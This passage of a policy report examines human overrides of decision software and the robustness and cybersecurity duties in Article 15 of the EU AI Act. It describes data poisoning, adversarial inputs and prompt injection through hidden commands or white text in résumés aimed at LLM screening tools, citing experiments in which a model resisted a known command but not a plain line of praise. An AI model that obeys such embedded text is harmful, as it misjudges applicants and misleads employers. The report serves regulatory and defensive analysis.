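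De-Arteaga and colleagues' recalculation was a check of this kind, and it showed that a mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as updated family records. Saving the original inputs prevents most of these false alarms. But reconciliation can't detect false inputs, such as the altered answers behind Colombia's poverty scores.

None of these measures would have blocked ICE's change, because ICE controlled the software. A log could still have recorded who approved the change, and published monthly counts would have shown recommendations for release falling to zero.

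### Reasons, patterns and second reviewers

Operators often ask officials to give a reason for an override. In Kentucky, a judge could meet this requirement by saying a few words, such as "flight risk", to a court employee over the phone. That reveals little, since the score was already supposed to measure flight risk. A useful reason identifies a fact the software missed or got wrong, which a reviewer can check. But if only overrides require an explanation, officials have an incentive to accept bad recommendations to save time. An operator can reduce this incentive by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where the official agreed with the software.

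Reviewing many overrides together can reveal patterns that a single case would not. Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate risk score and demand cash bail when the defendant was Black, according to a 2019 study cited by The Intercept (2020). The state did not oversee how judges used the scores. Reviewers should compare officials who handle similar cases and count harsh and lenient overrides separately, because a total can hide a strong bias in one direction.

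The number of overrides is a poor measure of quality. In Angelova and colleagues' study, the better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates. Outcomes are more informative, but the average judge in that study had only about 610 cases and 110 overrides. In roughly half of those overrides, the judge detained someone the algorithm would have released, so there was no outcome to check. A benefits agency has an easier task, because it can investigate a random sample of the claims its staff cleared.

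Operators can also test staff with cases in which the software is known to be wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends including such cases in training. It also argues that where managers measure how many cases staff complete, overriding the software should not harm an official's career.

A second reviewer can catch both improper overrides and bad recommendations, but only if they are independent enough to disagree. Allegheny required a supervisor's approval to skip a mandatory investigation, but staff still skipped about a third of them. At ICE, supervisors instead backed the new software by overruling officers who released people. A reviewer outside that chain of command, who assessed the case before seeing the score or the first decision, would be less likely to repeat the same error. The reviewer also needs enough time to examine the evidence. Reviewing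 every case this way could nearly double the work, so an operator might reserve it for the most serious decisions and a random sample of the rest.

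## The European Union's robustness requirement for high-risk AI

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure against outsiders who try to manipulate them. In July 2026, the EU postponed this requirement until December 2027 at the earliest.

### What Article 15 requires

The European Commission's *Article 15* reproduces the full text, which first requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The instructions for use must state how accurate the system is and by which metrics.

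Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. Developers must also eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system that keeps learning after its release takes in its own biased outputs as new data. A fraud check that learns from its own past approvals could develop such a loop if its mistakes lean in one direction.

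Paragraph 5 deals with attackers. High-risk systems must withstand "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. "Where appropriate", the technical solutions must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which corrupts a ready-made component used in training
- adversarial examples or model evasion, meaning inputs designed to make the model err
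- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read the robustness paragraph as covering accidental problems and the cybersecurity paragraph as covering deliberate ones. But *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) counts resistance to deliberate subversion by "users or third parties" as robustness. The disagreement matters for anyone who interferes on purpose but is not a third party, because Nolte and colleagues' reading could leave that person outside both paragraphs.

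### Which systems are high-risk, and who must comply

Annex III of the Act lists the areas in which AI systems can count as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates borrowers as examples. The list also includes access to essential public services, migration and the administration of justice, so European equivalents of Colombia's poverty score, ICE's detention tool and Brazil's Galileu could all qualify. *The EU AI Act and cybersecurity* (Jugel, 2025), a presentation by a legal officer at the European AI Office, puts spam filters in the minimal-risk group, for which the Act has no rules. The annex's entry on remote biometric identification excludes systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a bank's selfie check.

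A system on the high-risk list stays there even if a person makes the final decision. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission explained in draft guidelines published in May 2026 that human involvement does not change a system's purpose. Under the draft, linked systems also count as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. An employer therefore could not avoid the rules by having one model list each applicant's qualifications and another pick the shortlist.

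The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. Most of the operators in the earlier cases would be deployers, but Article 15 is mainly the provider's responsibility. Providers must also manage risks, document the system, declare that it conforms to the Act and register it. Deployers have lighter duties, such as telling people that they use AI and assigning competent staff to oversee it (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?*, 2026). Some must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before using the system. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027.

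A deployer that has developed nothing still becomes a provider if it puts its own brand on a high-risk system, modifies one substantially, or uses a general-purpose chatbot for a high-risk task such as sifting CVs.

A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's language model is responsible for the whole tool. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff on how to meet this responsibility. They warn in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that the model's supplier may not share the technical information required. The company can test for itself whether hidden text changes an applicant's score, but it usually cannot search the model's pretraining data for planted documents.

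### What applies in December 2026

Article 15 was due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed it. The law is *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for these systems as 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. The delay also covers the duties on logging and human oversight.

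Other parts of the Act already apply, including bans on practices such as social scoring and rules for suppliers of general-purpose models. Borrowers now also have a right to human intervention in automated credit checks under a separate directive.

The EU said it changed the law because technical standards and the national bodies that will supervise compliance were late, which made complying more burdensome than expected. The standards matter because Article 15 contains no test methods. European standards bodies write the standards at the Commission's request, and once a standard is listed in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

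The standard for paragraph 5 is a draft, prEN 18282, published as CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The public could comment on it from 15 May until mid-July 2026, according to CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) and the German standards body, DIN (2026), and neither listing shows a later stage. A formal vote would normally follow, but CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional measure to speed up AI standards that lets a draft skip the vote if it passes the comment stage. The committee then deals with the comments in the next version. This saves months, but providers might rely on a first version with weaknesses that commenters had already pointed out.

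### Is a job applicant an unauthorised third party?

The Act does not define "third party". It defines "operator" broadly, as a provider, deployer, importer or distributor, among others (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* has the full list). A job applicant is none of these, so on the most natural reading an applicant is a third party. The EU's data protection law would exclude the applicant, because its definition of a third party leaves out the person whom the data describe. But that definition helps to determine who may handle personal data, and the AI Act does not adopt it.

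It is harder to say whether the applicant is "unauthorised". An employer invites applicants to send résumés and expects the résumés to influence the score, but does not invite applicants to give the software instructions. The third condition, that the person exploits a vulnerability of the system, distinguishes the cases better. The last column of the table is an interpretation, not a ruling.

| What the résumé contains | What it exploits | Fit with paragraph 5 |
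|---|---|---|
| Hidden command | The model's failure to separate the employer's instructions from the applicant's text | Strong |
| Hidden list of skills | Software that extracts text no person would see | Arguable |
| Visible lie | An employer that does not check claims | Weak |

The draft standard supports the first row, because its definition of indirect prompt injection covers instructions embedded in documents. A hidden list of skills contains no instructions, but it might count as model evasion, which the draft defines as altering a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. A provider could reply that the model behaved correctly but received false information. This uncertainty affects most real cases, because applicants who hide text mostly hide claims rather than instructions.

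The applicant's motive may matter too. Article 15 says "unauthorised", but recital 76, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to "malicious third parties", and the draft standard repeats that phrase in its definition of cybersecurity. An applicant who hides a list of skills they really have, because they fear the software will overlook them, is arguably unauthorised but hardly malicious. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not override its articles.

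No authority has settled any of this. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) covers only which systems are high-risk and leaves the requirements to later guidance. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The answer determines whether Article 15 requires the provider to build a system that withstands manipulation by applicants. The article does not punish applicants in either case. The provider must ensure accuracy regardless, but that duty is a weak substitute for a duty to resist manipulation. If 1 percent of résumés contain hidden text and the system misjudges every one of them, its overall accuracy falls by at most one percentage point. A provider could therefore declare high accuracy and still sell a system that anyone can manipulate with a line of white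 text.

### Staff who alter outputs

Article 15 does not specify whether a "third party" is someone outside the provider or outside the deployer. The difference matters if, for example, an employee of a benefits agency secretly lowers a claimant's risk score. The change is unauthorised, but in ordinary language an employee is not a third party to their own employer. However, Article 15 is about how the provider designs the system, and the agency's staff are outsiders to the provider, so they are arguably third parties.

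Nolte and colleagues note that paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions, while paragraph 4 also requires organisational measures. Deployers have their own organisational duties under Article 26, which requires them to use the system according to its instructions. On this reading, the provider must supply a system that can restrict who edits a score, and the employer must set and enforce those restrictions.

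The draft standard would not add much here. It leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, and an employee who edits a database using a password that too many people have is exploiting a conventional weakness. The draft does include organisational controls, but only as recommendations in an annex.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people in charge be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, so an official who openly overrides a recommendation within their authority can't be committing a security breach. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) counts 12 requirements in Article 14 and classifies eight as addressing risks specific to AI, including automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too much) and too little human intervention. These requirements are better suited to staff who follow bad advice than to staff who reject good advice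 for bad reasons, as many of the bail judges did.

Logging is the duty most likely to expose an insider. But a log of the model's operation would record the benefit claimant's original score and could miss a later edit in another database. How much the log must cover may depend on a separate standard, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which was also a draft in May 2026.

Jugel's presentation lists logging and human oversight alongside resistance to attacks in its summary of the Act's cybersecurity requirements. This suggests the AI Office sees all three as parts of one defence, although a slide is not a legal interpretation. Neither the Commission nor the Court has decided whether paragraph 5 covers insiders.

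Article 15's language on third parties does not cover an organisation that changes its own system, as ICE did. In Europe, however, a substantial modification could make the agency a provider, with all of a provider's duties, including those in Article 15.

### A general duty or agreed tests

A general duty can cover attacks that lawmakers did not foresee. Article 15 does not mention prompt injection, but "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" describes a hidden command well. The draft standard also has a section on threats to generative AI, which standards bodies can revise without a new law. The article's wording also suits very different systems, from credit formulas to language models.

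Providers may prepare for a fixed test rather than for real attacks. In the peer review experiments, GPT-5 mini mostly resisted a well-known hidden command but not a plain sentence of praise, so it would have passed a legal test based on that command.

Critics object that without agreed tests nobody can check whether resilience is "appropriate". *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) finds that the definition of robustness and the related provisions are not specific enough, and argues for standards suited to each context. Punzi and colleagues ask what numerical threshold would count as appropriate for a recruitment tool. *Article 15*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists the strength of a system's cybersecurity among the points that need a judgement in context rather than a yes or no. It puts the maximum fine for non-compliance at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide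 annual turnover.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches Article 15 with methods such as stress tests, checks for changes in the data, and deliberately causing faults to see how the system responds. An inspector can confirm that a provider used these methods, but still has to decide how good the results must be. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes conceptual tests for adjusting safeguards to the risk, which would help structure that decision but would not set a numerical threshold.

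In the résumé experiments, a provider could truthfully report the low attack success rate that Roy and colleagues' defences achieved on some models against a fixed set of attacks, but an inspector could not tell from that figure what a persistent applicant could achieve. The strongest defences that Mu and colleagues tested also led the model to accept far fewer honest applicants. Article 15 requires both accuracy and security but gives no rule for how much of one a provider may give up for the other.

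Standards can set numerical limits where testers agree on the attack. NIST, for example, limits how often an identity check may accept a fake shown to the camera. The draft European standard is meant to provide objective criteria for judging whether a measure is adequate, and has sections on adversarial testing, how much testers should assume an attacker knows, and acceptance criteria. It also lets providers use other measures where a technique is not reasonably attainable, if they justify those measures in the technical documentation. This is sensible for methods that are still immature, but it means an inspector will have to settle some disputes about what is appropriate by reading the provider's own explanation.
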